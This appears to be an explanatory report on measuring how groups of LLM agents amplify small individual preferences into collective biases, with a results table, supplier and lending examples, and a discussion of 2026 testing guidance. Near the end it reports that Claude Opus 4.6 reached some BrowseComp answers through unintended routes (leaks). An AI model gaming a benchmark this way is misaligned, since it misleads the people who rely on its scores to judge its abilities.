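A report should give the individual bias, the collective bias and the difference between them, all for the same named option. Reporting only the strength of each bias would hide a reversal. The table shows an example for the letter M in two of Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiments.

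| | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, no history | 50.8% | about 50% |
| Majority vote of 24 separate copies (calculated) | 53% | about 50% |
| Groups that settled on M | 40 of 40 (100%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| 95% confidence interval for groups | 91% to 100% | 48% to 79% |
| Difference between group and one copy | 49 points | about 15 points |
| Group size in these runs | 24 | 24 |
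| Start in these runs | no history | no history |

The chance that a single copy gives an answer is not quite comparable to the chance that a whole group agrees on it, because pooling separate answers can enlarge a preference even without interaction. Comparing the group's result with a majority vote of separate answers therefore gives a better estimate of what interaction adds.

The last two rows are needed because forty wins for M show only what happens to 24 agents with no history, not what 1,000 agents would do or whether a group that started on Q could stay there. The report should also list the prompts, model version, temperature, memory length, network and number of runs that ended without agreement.

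When agents make decisions about people, the tester should measure how the decisions affect those people as well as how much the agents agree. Wu and colleagues distinguish the disparities that a whole system produces from those of its individual agents. In a lending system, for example, the tester might measure the gap in approval rates between equally qualified groups of applicants, first with one agent and then with the full team.

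### When is an amplified preference harmful?

A strong collective bias can be harmless or even useful. If agents need a common date format, it may not matter which one they choose, and a predictable choice saves time. The harm depends on who gains or loses from the preference and how often the system repeats it.

Suppose a company's agents divide 1,000 orders between two equally good suppliers. If each order were placed by one agent with a 51% chance of choosing the first supplier, that supplier would get about 510 orders and the other about 490. If a group of agents made each decision and always settled on the first supplier, the other would get none. Each order would still be a reasonable choice, so reviewing the orders one by one would not reveal the problem.

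It also matters whether different groups favour the same option. If many companies use such agents and each group settles on a supplier by chance, both suppliers will find customers. But if the groups share a collective bias, one supplier could lose business everywhere.

When a question has a right answer, the tester can check whether interaction moves the group towards it. In El and colleagues' experiments, groups became more accurate at mathematics after exchanging messages, because wrong majorities switched to the right answer more often than right majorities switched to a wrong one. On political statements, discussion often moved opinions towards the political right. There is no answer key to show whether that is an improvement, but a system meant to summarise public opinion shouldn't change the balance it reports.

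The developer should therefore decide before testing how large a preference is acceptable, and for which decisions. Choosing the limit afterwards makes it easy to excuse whatever the test finds. If the preference exceeds the limit, it may not be worth having the agents agree on a choice. For instance, the company could use the agents only to decide which suppliers are good enough, and assign orders between equal suppliers at random.

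### What developers and governments said in 2026

The Australian AI Safety Institute and the 2026 Singapore Consensus already recommend testing agents together. A tester who follows their advice but runs each group only once could still miss a collective bias.

Anthropic has begun studying interactions between agents, according to *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which its Frontier Red Team published on 13 August 2026. The team expects these interactions to increase soon, but writes that it "still [has] a lot of uncertainty" about how they will look at scale.

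Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its test results, compares one agent with several on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. The multi-agent version scored 86.57% and the best single-agent version 83.73%. These scores measure capability, so we cannot use them to tell whether a group favours one of several equally good answers.

The card's list of corrections also shows how a comparison can become uneven. Anthropic found that the model had reached some answers in unintended ways. It marked three more single-agent answers wrong without rerunning those questions, but for the multi-agent version it removed the leaks and reran 11 questions, and the model still got eight right. Both scores fell by 0.24 points. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the multi-agent version's lead would have been about 2.2 points instead of 2.8.
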